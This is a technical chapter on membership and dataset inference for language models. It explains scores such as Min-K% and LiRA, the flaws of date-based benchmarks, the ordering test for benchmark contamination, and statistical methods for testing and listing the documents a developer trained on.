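As with an AI judge, a developer can measure the automatic labeler's mistakes by having experts check a random sample. If the labeler approves an answer that contains a false claim in 5% of all cases, a 90% guarantee becomes a guarantee of at least 85%.

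## Testing whether one document was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues studied it as a privacy problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They attacked classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where the mere presence of a record is sensitive. Authors and publishers now ask whether their books were used to train language models.

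### What counts as a member

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, define membership for any run of tokens $s$. If $\mathcal D$ is the set of training documents, then

$$s \text{ is a member} \iff \text{some document } d\in\mathcal D \text{ contains } s \text{ without a break.}$$

By this definition, a whole book is a member only if its complete text is in the training data, but a passage can be a member even if the rest of the book is missing. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether to test for the book or for a passage.

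Suppose a developer leaves a novel out of the training data but includes reviews that quote 20 of its paragraphs. Those paragraphs are members of the training data even though the novel is not, and the model may predict them very well. An auditor who tests only the quoted paragraphs could wrongly conclude that the developer trained on the novel.

If the developer trained on the first edition of a book and the auditor tests a revised second edition, the second edition is a non-member, although most of its paragraphs are members. The difference between editions matters little if one publisher owns both, but a great deal if the first is in the public domain and the second is not.

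A translation shares almost no runs of tokens with the original. Training on the French translation of an English novel doesn't make the English text a member of the training set, even if the model learns the whole plot. To detect that use, the auditor would have to test the French text.

A document left out of the training data can still share many phrases with documents in it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in the Pile, a public training collection with an official held-out portion. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training portion. For code from GitHub, the figure was 76.9%.

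Tests can produce both false positives and false negatives on near-copies. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an investigator accusing a company in court and the company discrediting the investigator by demonstrating these errors. They argue that the attacks can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorized, but not which of them the developer used.

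Duan and colleagues found that membership tests on language models can miss a lightly reworded training text even when most of its content is intact. They replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with tokens of similar meaning, then applied thresholds that flagged 10% of real non-members. The tests flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the altered members.

### Scores for a single text

Perplexity, the simplest score, averages over every token. But most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on the text. Min-K% uses only the hardest ones. If $\mathcal T_K$ is the set of the $K$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

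$$\text{Min-}K\%=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T_K|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_K}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

A higher score is stronger evidence that the text was in the training data. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few names or odd phrases to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities.

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, its Min-K% score with $K=50$ is the average of log 0.1 and log 0.25, or −1.84. A second text of four tokens with a probability of 0.316 each would have the same perplexity, about 3.2, but a Min-K% score of −1.15. By this measure, the second text looks more like training data.

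Min-K%++ also considers what else the model might have predicted. It replaces each log-probability with

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution at that position. The score is the average of the lowest $K$% of these values. Suppose the actual token has a probability of 0.1. If one other token has the remaining 0.9, then $z_t=-3$, because the model strongly expected something else. If instead the actual token is one of five with probability 0.1, and ten others have 0.05 each, then $z_t=+1$, because nothing was more likely.

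This score requires the full next-token distribution or equivalent summaries, as Niu and colleagues point out, and companies often don't provide these for commercial models. The O'Reilly quiz avoids the problem because it needs only the model's written answers.

All three scores still depend on how predictable the text is in itself. A reference model, meaning a second language model that probably did not train on the text, can help correct for this. Let $\mathcal L$ be a model's loss on the text, the logarithm of its perplexity. The score is

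$$\mathcal L_{\text{target}}(x)-\mathcal L_{\text{reference}}(x),$$

and a lower value is stronger evidence. A standard software licence is easy for both models, so the difference is close to zero. If a novel has a perplexity of 8 under the target model and 12 under the reference model, the difference is log(8/12) = −0.41. A cheaper correction divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text compresses well.

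Finding a good reference model is hard because it should have trained on the same kinds of text as the target model but on different documents, and developers all collect many of the same web pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly.

The strongest attacks train their own reference models, some with the text and some without it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, fits one bell curve to the losses of each group and compares their heights at the target model's loss:

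$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\mathcal L_{\text{target}}(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\mathcal L_{\text{target}}(x))}.$$

Suppose models trained with the text have an average loss of 2.9 on it, models trained without it average 3.0, and losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.85 is then 2.7 times as likely for a model trained with the text as for one trained without it. If the developer was equally likely to have used the text or not, the probability that a target model with this loss was trained on it is 73%. If the developer used one in 100 such texts, the probability is about 2.7%.

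### Why the null distribution is out of reach

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, use a thought experiment to define what it means for the developer to have left a text out. The developer collects a training set $D$ that includes the text $x$, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it and trained on everything else, including any reviews and quotations. The false positive rate is then

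$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\,\sim\,\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\big[\text{the test flags } x\big].$$

The text is fixed here, and the randomness comes from training the model $f$. Researchers who build a small model can estimate this rate by retraining it many times. An outsider who suspects that a commercial model was trained on the text can't do this, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training even if they did.

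Auditors therefore keep the one model they have, run the test on other texts that the developer certainly didn't use, and count how many it flags. The share flagged can be very different from the chance of wrongly flagging the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that gets a loss of 0 from half of all models trained without it and a loss of 1 from the other half, while every other unused text always gets a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag the first text half the time, but it would never flag the others, so auditors would estimate a false positive rate of zero.

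The rank p-value deals with this example by treating the choice of text, rather than the model, as random. If the auditor picks the target at random from 100 comparable texts, the chance of picking the odd one is 1 in 100. But a publisher picks the book it suspects was in the training data, rather than a random one, and then has to find comparable texts.

### Benchmarks that measured age instead of membership

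In 2023 researchers began to build test sets around the date when a model's training data ended. The best known, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after the start of 2023 as non-members. Others did the same with books and scientific papers from arXiv. Researchers then reported AUROCs of about 0.8 for several attacks.

Duan and colleagues got much worse results when members and non-members came from the same period. They tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using the Pile's held-out texts as non-members. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, with code from GitHub the main exception. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the reference-model attack had an AUC of 0.58 for Wikipedia. The AUC rose to 0.80 when they replaced the non-members with articles created after August 2023.

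In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested "blind" classifiers that used only the texts, for example which words they contained, and not the model. These classifiers still separated members from non-members better than the best published attacks. Most of the results below are true positive rates (TPR), the share of members that a method flags, at a fixed false positive rate.

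| Test set | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two neighboring months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checking whether a WikiMIA text mentioned a date in 2023 or later beat the best attack. The classifier for the arXiv papers from all earlier dates used the years of the works they cited.

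The Gutenberg set shows how hard it is to remove such differences. Its creators matched the books by original publication date, using only books from 1850 to 1910. But Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its website later, after it had changed the format of its prefaces. For example, a link that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Even without the prefaces, a blind classifier flagged 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Das and colleagues had to rebuild the Gutenberg and arXiv sets, which were not public, so those comparisons are approximate.

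Meeus and colleagues ran a similar check on six datasets that more than ten papers had used, and their blind classifier often had a higher AUC than the attacks. Some of these researchers had helped create this kind of test set.

The success of the blind classifiers shows that a high score on these benchmarks is no evidence that an attack detects membership. It doesn't show that the attacks detect nothing about membership, because the classifiers had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, which most of the attacks lacked. The objection to these benchmarks also applies, at least in part, to the O'Reilly study.

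Both groups recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random before training. This would show which attacks work on those models, but would not give an error rate for a commercial model with secret training data.

### The argument that such tests cannot prove training use

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that no membership test on ordinary text, including any future one, can provide convincing evidence against the developer of a large commercial model. Their argument has four premises:

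1. Convincing evidence requires a test with a demonstrably low false positive rate.
2. The false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag the text if the developer had trained the model without it.
3. An outsider cannot retrain the model to find out how often this happens.
4. No other texts can reliably stand in for the missing comparison.

If all four premises are true, an outsider can't show that the evidence is convincing. The third is hard to dispute for today's large models, so most of the disagreement is about the fourth. Zhang and colleagues defend the fourth premise by examining three kinds of substitute.

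Texts from after the cutoff differ in age from the text being tested, which causes the problem that Das and colleagues demonstrated. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them helps only an owner whose text appeared in that short period. This test may also have no power, because a developer with an official cutoff of April 2023 may have last collected a particular website in 2022. Some developers also add later data without changing the official date, so texts assumed to be non-members may be members.

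The third substitute is unpublished material, such as earlier drafts of a news article. Drafts are usually less polished than the final version, which alone could explain a difference in perplexity. A subtler problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other free content, with every excerpt from the novels removed. The model would still assign the published text a far higher probability than the same text with the name Leo Osborne, because its training data contains so much about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

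Zhang and colleagues prove that an owner doesn't need to retrain the model if the published text was drawn at random from a list of candidates. The rank p-value is then valid with the other candidates as comparison texts, provided the draw can affect the model only through training on the published text. Owners can meet these conditions by inserting random marks in their texts before publication, but they can't do this for a book already on sale. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim output from a model as evidence that it was trained on the text.

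Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accept that certainty about a single text is out of reach. They instead produce a list of texts identified as training data and limit its false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed texts that were not in the training data. On WikiMIA, with a limit of 5%, 4.9% of the listed texts were false discoveries, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method.

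This doesn't answer the argument, because the guarantee still requires the known non-members to come from the same distribution as the unused texts under investigation. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using texts from after the cutoff as the known non-members, which works on WikiMIA because all its unused texts are recent. In a real dispute, the unused texts on a publisher's list would be as old as the used ones, and the method could flag them as used because of their age.

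Meeus and colleagues propose adapting regression discontinuity design, which economists use to study rules with a sharp threshold. Language and topics change gradually, so a slow drift in scores with publication date is weak evidence about training. A sudden jump exactly at the training-data cutoff would be harder to explain in any other way. However, sudden news can also cause a jump. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. The method also can't directly test whether texts published years before the cutoff were in the training data.

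The argument of Zhang and colleagues best supports the claim that an auditor who uses stand-in texts can't calculate the false positive rate, and so can't guarantee that it is low. The auditor could still give good reasons to think it is low. Such reasons would be easier to find for an obscure technical manual that nobody quotes than for Harry Potter.

### The strongest attacks under clean conditions

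Even with a perfect comparison group, a test fails if the text left too little trace in the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could detect under highly favorable conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They trained each model on a random half of a larger pool, so members and non-members differed only by chance. The attacker used LiRA with 128 reference models, about 64 of which had been trained on any given text.

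When the models trained on each text once, with the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would hardly have helped. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores under a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members of the training set and 287 were false positives. The model had trained on about 7 million texts, so the attack found only one member in 10,000 at that threshold. Half of the texts in the pool were members. If there had been ten times as many non-members, about 80% of the texts above the threshold would have been false positives.

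The attack's result for a given text also varied between models. For each text, Hayes and colleagues calculated how likely the attack was to identify it as training data for each model that had trained on it. The average probability was 0.54, barely better than a coin toss, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 across models. The attack could therefore classify the same text as a member for one model and a non-member for another, even though both had trained on it.

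The largest of these models is very small by current standards. Larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data stayed the same, but there was no clear trend when the data grew in proportion to the model. The experiments therefore don't establish how well the same attack would work on a leading commercial model.

### Why one pass leaves a weak trace

A novel of 150,000 tokens makes up one part in 100 million of a training set with 15 trillion tokens. It contributes to a handful of small adjustments to the model's parameters, and later data keeps changing the same parameters. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were easier to detect, which suggests that later training partly erases the effect of earlier texts. Duan and colleagues found that attacks on Pythia models worked best early in training and generally got worse with more training data.

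Including a novel in the training data reduces the model's loss on that novel only slightly, because the model learns most of the same things, such as grammar, common phrases and how dialogue works, from the rest of the data. This small reduction is hard to detect because texts differ so much in how predictable they are.

Training on a document repeatedly makes it much easier to detect. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, a model trained repeatedly on about 524,000 texts. The AUC was 0.60 after one pass, 0.86 after two, 0.94 after three and close to 1 after 13. With 7 million texts, ten passes raised the AUC only from 0.57 to 0.80.

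Copies of a popular book across the web could have a similar effect. The books that leave the strongest traces are probably also the ones people quote and discuss most, so an auditor would have the most trouble telling whether a model was trained on these books or only on texts about them.

### Why AUC misleads in an accusation

AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates too high for any court to accept. A test that correctly rules out half of all non-members but can't distinguish the other half from members has an AUC of 0.75, yet at a 1% false positive rate it flags only 2% of members. A test that identifies 10% of members with certainty and classifies all other documents at random has an AUC of only 0.55, but it would be far more useful to someone making an accusation.

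Hayes and colleagues found that a second pass over the training data raised the attack's AUC from 0.63 to 0.74 but made the attack slightly worse at very low false positive rates.

In November 2026, Niu and colleagues reported tests of whether a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had trained on particular scientific papers. The papers it had not trained on came from the held-out portion of the Pile. At a 1% false positive rate, perplexity flagged 4.2% of the papers the model had trained on, and Min-K% flagged 3.8%. Their own method, which combines several scores across a paper's passages, flagged 15.6% and had an AUC of 0.755. A version that simply averaged across passages had a slightly higher AUC, 0.760, but flagged only 7.4%.

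Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 papers, 100 of which the developer used for training. At a 1% false positive rate, either test would wrongly flag nine of the other 900 on average. Perplexity would correctly flag about four papers, so 68% of its accusations would be false. The combined method would correctly flag about 16, so 37% of its accusations would be false.

The combined method's AUC is higher than anything Hayes and colleagues achieved with models that saw each text once. This may be because the papers are much longer than typical web pages and offer more evidence. But the method also learns how to weight its scores from documents whose status the auditor already knows, and the auditor may need the developer's help to get such labels. Because it learns from labels, it could pick up accidental differences between the Pile's two portions. A blind classifier trained on the same papers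 would help check for this.

Detection can work much better on fine-tuning data. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with two passes over 89,732 medical questions and answers. At a 1% false positive rate, their method flagged 53.5% of the training records. A simpler score, the drop in loss between the original model and the fine-tuned one, had an AUC of 0.76 on the same records but flagged only 1.5% of them, hardly more than the 1% expected by chance.

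Repetition alone doesn't explain the better detection. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model for ten passes over 10,000 synthetic texts, their method flagged only 15.2% of them at the same false positive rate. In both fine-tuning tests, the auditor could also query the model from before fine-tuning. That is realistic when a company adapts a public model, but an auditor investigating pretraining has no earlier version to compare.

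## Testing a whole collection, and listing the documents used

A test that detects only a few percent of a publisher's papers can still show that a developer trained on the publisher's archive, because small signals add up over many documents. Establishing which papers the developer used is a separate and harder problem. Similarly, thousands of throws can show that a die is slightly loaded without showing which throws the loading changed.

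### How weak signals add up

Suppose that training on a text raises its membership score by $d$ standard deviations. An auditor compares the average score of $n$ suspect texts with the average of $n$ texts that the developer did not use. If the texts are independent, the expected gap, in standard errors, is

$$z=d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

When $d=0.1$, the score is nearly useless for a single text, with an AUC of 0.53. With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is 0.7, which chance could easily explain. With 1,000 in each group, $z$ is 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.01. With 5,000, $z$ is 5 and the p-value is below one in a million.

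Unwanted differences between the suspect texts and the comparison group add up in the same way. If the suspect texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher because they are about easier topics, 5,000 of them will produce the same tiny p-value even if the model was never trained on them. Testing a collection therefore solves the problem of weak signals but makes a well-matched comparison group even more important.

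### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, built a test on this principle. They imagine an author who suspects a developer of training on published books, and who also has unpublished writing of the same kind, such as rejected drafts. A trusted third party obtains the model's token probabilities and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide both the suspect texts and the unpublished texts into two halves, A and B.
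2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in half A, including perplexity, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models.
3. Fit a linear regression to these scores that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for unpublished ones.
4. Apply the regression to half B, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts get lower predictions on average.

The regression is needed because different scores work on different kinds of text. One score, based on whether replacing words with synonyms makes a text less predictable, did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on medical abstracts. Testing on half B prevents a pattern found by accident in half A from counting as evidence.

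The test worked for Pythia models on all 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts from the training portion and 1,000 held-out texts, every p-value was below the chosen threshold of 0.1, and many were below $10^{-30}$. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When Maini and colleagues compared held-out texts with other held-out texts, every p-value was above 0.5.

A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, but their way of combining results makes it stricter. They repeat the test on ten random divisions into halves and report

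$$p=1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i),$$

which is never smaller than the largest of the ten p-values. Ten equal p-values would each have to be about 0.01 to pass. The rule probably also explains why no comparison of held-out texts came close to a false alarm, since ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999.

### When the comparison texts do not match

The regression learns any difference between the two groups that affects the model's scores, whether or not training caused it. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that this can cause a false positive. They divided the posts from one person's blog at random into three groups, fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first, and tested whether it had been trained on the second, using the third as the comparison. The model had not been trained on the second group, but the test gave a false positive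 in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

Zhao and colleagues blame small differences in topic between posts. Random assignment rules out a systematic difference, so the main fault may be that the test treats passages from one post as independent. With 25 passages per post and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the true standard error is 1.8 times the one the t-test uses, so an apparent $z$ of 3 should be 1.6. An auditor could avoid this error by treating each post as one observation, but would then have far fewer observations.

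To fix this, they generate the comparison texts themselves. They train a small language model on part of the author's writing and have it write new endings for the rest. Because machine-written endings differ from real ones, they train two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the improvement should come from the suspect model having been trained on the real endings.

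*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested this method, dataset inference and a third method on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct. The manufactured comparison needed a lot of text. With 2,000 documents from each source, it was right in 12 of 32 checks, fewer than the 16 that an auditor would get right by always answering "not used". With nearly all the available text, it was right in 23 of the 32.

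Dataset inference gave 28 correct results out of 32 on parts of the Pile, where the comparison was sound. It did worse on OLMo 2, whose developers disclose its training data. Zarzecki and colleagues used the official test questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as the comparison for the benchmarks' training questions. The method wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had been trained on both sets of training questions, probably because the test questions differ from the training questions in difficulty or style.

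*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to make comparison material from random strings that already occur in a collection, such as cryptographic hashes. For each string, the method generates 127 new ones of the same format and ranks the real string among them. If the model did not train on the real string, every rank is equally likely, so the rank p-value is valid. The method suits computer code, but few novels contain such strings.

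Another practical obstacle is that companies often hide token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need them, for models that customers can fine-tune. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. They change more if the model has already trained on the collection. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses reference models instead, but its method fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts.

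### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that needs no outside texts. Many datasets, such as lists of exam questions, come in an arbitrary order. That order should be no more predictable than any other to a model that was not trained on the dataset, but a model that was may have memorized which question follows which.

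The auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for many random shuffles. If the examples are exchangeable, the published order is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of these probabilities, so the rank p-value applies.

To get very small p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 consecutive blocks. For each block $i$, they compute

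$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\text{average of }\log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

and use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. If 50 blocks have an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{50}=0.28$. The average is then 2.1 standard errors above zero, for a p-value of about 0.02.

One experiment tested the method on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmark files. The method did not detect the three files that appeared once in the training data, which had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. The files that appeared ten or more times had p-values below one in a billion. In a second experiment, detection became reliable when a file appeared about four times.

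Oren and colleagues tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign that the models had been trained on the benchmark files. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Among about 30 tests, a value that small would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and they treat it as borderline.

The order of examples in a file may not be arbitrary. Numbered examples, or neighboring questions on the same topic, make the published order more predictable to any model. Oren and colleagues checked for this by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmarks, and excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files as a result.

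The check matters for later uses of the test. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model tested except one. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that was not trained on it would assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders.

The ordering test is of little use for books already on sale. The chapters of a novel have a natural order, so shuffling them makes the text less predictable whether or not the model trained on it. The articles in a newspaper's archive could be shuffled, but if the developer collected them as separate web pages, the model was never trained on their order.

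### From passages to a document score

Dataset inference and the ordering test give one answer for a whole collection. Niu and colleagues also list the documents the developer probably used, taking documents rather than passages as the units of analysis. Their method needs three sets of comparison documents: a fitting set of known members and non-members, a base set of non-members, and a separate calibration set of non-members.

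They first cut every document into chunks. For each chunk, they compute several membership scores, $e_1,\dots,e_d$, and combine them by logistic regression:

$$e_{\text{com}}=\hat\beta_0+\sum_{r=1}^{d}\hat\beta_r e_r.$$

The auditor fits the weights on the fitting set, and the resulting score estimates the log-odds that a chunk comes from a member. The auditor then freezes the weights and ranks each chunk's score among the scores of the base set's chunks, which gives chunk $j$ a rank p-value $p_j$.

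A developer's use of a document may leave a trace in only a few memorable passages, and an ordinary average would bury them. Niu and colleagues therefore use the Cauchy combination. For a document with $J$ chunks, the score is

$$T=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cot(\pi p_j).$$

The cotangent is zero at $p_j=0.5$ and grows very quickly as $p_j$ approaches zero. Suppose a paper has eight chunks, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. The first contributes 318 and the others contribute nothing, so $T=318/8=39.8$. A second paper whose eight chunks all have p-values of 0.2 has $T=1.4$, although its average p-value is lower.

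The formula is symmetric, so a chunk with a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 and would cancel the first paper's strong passage. Restricting p-values to a fixed range slightly inside 0 and 1 limits the effect of any one chunk but does not remove the symmetry.

If the chunks were independent, $T$ would follow a known distribution, the standard Cauchy, and its p-value would be

$$u=\frac12-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

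This gives 0.008 for the first paper and 0.2 for the second. But chunks of one paper are dependent because they share a subject and an author, so Niu and colleagues do not rely on this formula to test a document. They also compute $T$ for each calibration document and rank the target's $T$ among these values, so dependence within a document does not invalidate the test.

### The global test

To test a collection as a whole, Niu and colleagues compare its values of $u$ with those of the calibration documents. They use the energy distance,

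$$\mathcal E=2\,\mathbb E|U-V|-\mathbb E|U-U'|-\mathbb E|V-V'|,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are values from the collection and $V$ and $V'$ are values from the calibration set. The distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the collection has two documents with values 0.1 and 0.3, and the calibration set has two with values 0.5 and 0.7. The average distance between the groups is 0.4. The average distance within each group is 0.1, counting each document's zero distance from itself. The energy distance is therefore $2\times0.4-0.1-0.1=0.6$. If the documents with values 0.3 and 0.5 swapped groups, the energy distance would fall to 0.2. With realistic numbers of documents, the auditor shuffles the group labels many times and computes a p-value from how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the original distance.

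This test can detect patterns that a comparison of averages would miss, such as a few documents with extreme scores in an otherwise normal collection. But it also rejects when a collection looks less like training data than the calibration set does, so an auditor has to check which way the scores differ before treating a rejection as evidence of training.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg list

To make the list, Niu and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which also selects trustworthy chatbot answers, to the documents' rank p-values. With $m$ documents and a limit $q$ on the false discovery rate, it finds the largest $k$ for which

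$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and lists the $k$ documents with the smallest p-values. Here is the calculation for five documents with $q=0.10$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | No |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure lists the first three documents. It would still list three if the second p-value were 0.05, above its limit, because it lists every document up to the largest rank that passes. The stricter Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with $0.10/5=0.02$ and list only the first document. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false accusation, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of false accusations on the list.

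The size of the calibration set limits which documents can be listed. In a collection of 100 documents with $q=0.10$, a document that stands out alone needs a p-value of at most 0.001 to be listed, which requires at least 999 calibration documents. If 20 documents stand out together, each needs a p-value of at most 0.02, and 49 calibration documents could be enough.

All the documents share one calibration set, so their p-values are not independent. Niu and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate still stays below $q$ if, given the scores of the used documents, the scores of the calibration documents and the unused target documents are exchangeable.

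### Detecting a collection without identifying its members

Niu and colleagues drew 1,000 collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents for each setting and varied the share of members. The table gives the results when half the documents were members, with a 5% significance level for the global test and a 10% limit for the list.

| Training data | Collections the global test detects | Members on the list |
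|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text in fine-tuning | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers in fine-tuning | 100% | About 75% |

The list is short because the document score recognizes only 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate on these papers from the Pile. In a collection of 100 papers with 50 members, a cutoff of 0.01 would flag about eight members and, on average, 0.5 non-members. The procedure allows that cutoff only if at least ten papers fall below it, so it usually has to use a lower one, which flags even fewer papers. Even when all the papers were members, the list contained only 11% to 13% of them.

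If a test doesn't detect a collection, the developer may still have trained on some of it. When only 10% of the synthetic texts were in the training data, the global test detected between 9% and 26% of the collections, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

The average share of non-members on the lists stayed below 10% in all the main experiments. But an empty list counts as free of errors, just as an empty chatbot answer does, and this can lower the average. A publisher who gets a non-empty list therefore can't assume that 90% of the documents on it were used in training, especially when the signal is as weak as it is for the scientific papers.

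### How a mismatch affects the guarantees

If the real distribution of the scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most $\delta$, the error rate for a single document rises by at most $\delta$. Niu and colleagues prove the same for the global test at level $\alpha$ and for the list:

$$\text{global error}\le\alpha+\delta,\qquad \text{FDR}\le q+\delta.$$

The share of wrong names on the list is always between 0 and 1, so its average, the false discovery rate, can't change by more than $\delta$ when the probabilities change by at most $\delta$. With $q=0.10$ and $\delta=0.05$, that rate is at most 15%.

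But $\delta$ describes all the scores jointly, so small mismatches accumulate. Suppose each unused document in a collection tends to score 0.1 standard deviations higher than the calibration documents, and all the scores are independent and normally distributed. For one document, $\delta$ is about 0.04. For 100 documents and a much larger calibration set, it is nearly 0.4, and the theorem's limit on the error rate rises from 10% to almost 50%, though the real rate may be much lower.

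A mismatch can raise the false discovery rate in practice. In an experiment on the medical records, the rate rose above 10% when the calibration set contained too many long answers and only 10% of the target records were members.

The papers and medical records avoid a mismatch in age between members and non-members because their non-members come from held-out or withheld data. Niu and colleagues' study of books has this mismatch, since it treats 105 books published by 2021 as members and 60 books published in 2023 as non-members, leaving out those from 2022. As with other date-based benchmarks, a good result could come from the books' age rather than from whether the model was trained on them. An auditor who followed the researchers' suggestion to use texts published after a model's release as non-members would have the same problem.

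### Adjusting the list for the share of members

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than necessary when a collection contains many members. If a share $\pi$ of the documents are members, it keeps the false discovery rate at or below $(1-\pi)q$. With $q=0.10$ and half the documents being members, the limit is 5%, so the list is shorter than the auditor's 10% limit would allow.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues recover this lost power in Provable Training Data Identification. They estimate $\pi$, multiply every p-value by $1-\hat\pi$, and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. In the five-document example, an estimate of 70% would reduce the fourth p-value from 0.2 to 0.06, which is below its limit of 0.08, so the list would grow from three documents to four.

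The share of unused documents can be estimated from the largest p-values. Unused documents have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of members cluster near 0. If 1,000 documents were all unused, about 50 would have p-values above 0.95. If only 30 do, roughly 60% of the documents are unused and 40% are members. Liu, Zeng and colleagues refine this method by estimating the density of p-values at 1 and correcting the estimate for bias.

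The method of Liu, Zeng and colleagues needs only known non-members, whereas Niu and colleagues also need labeled members to fit their weights. However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution, and they prove their error limit only as the number of documents grows without bound. Niu and colleagues assume exchangeability, and their limit holds for any number of documents.

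Rescaling can also make a poor comparison group more harmful. Suppose the unused books in a publisher's catalog look more like training data than the calibration texts do. Their p-values will then be too small, so some of them will be wrongly listed as used even without rescaling. There will also be too few p-values near 1, so the auditor will overestimate the share of members and shrink all the p-values further.

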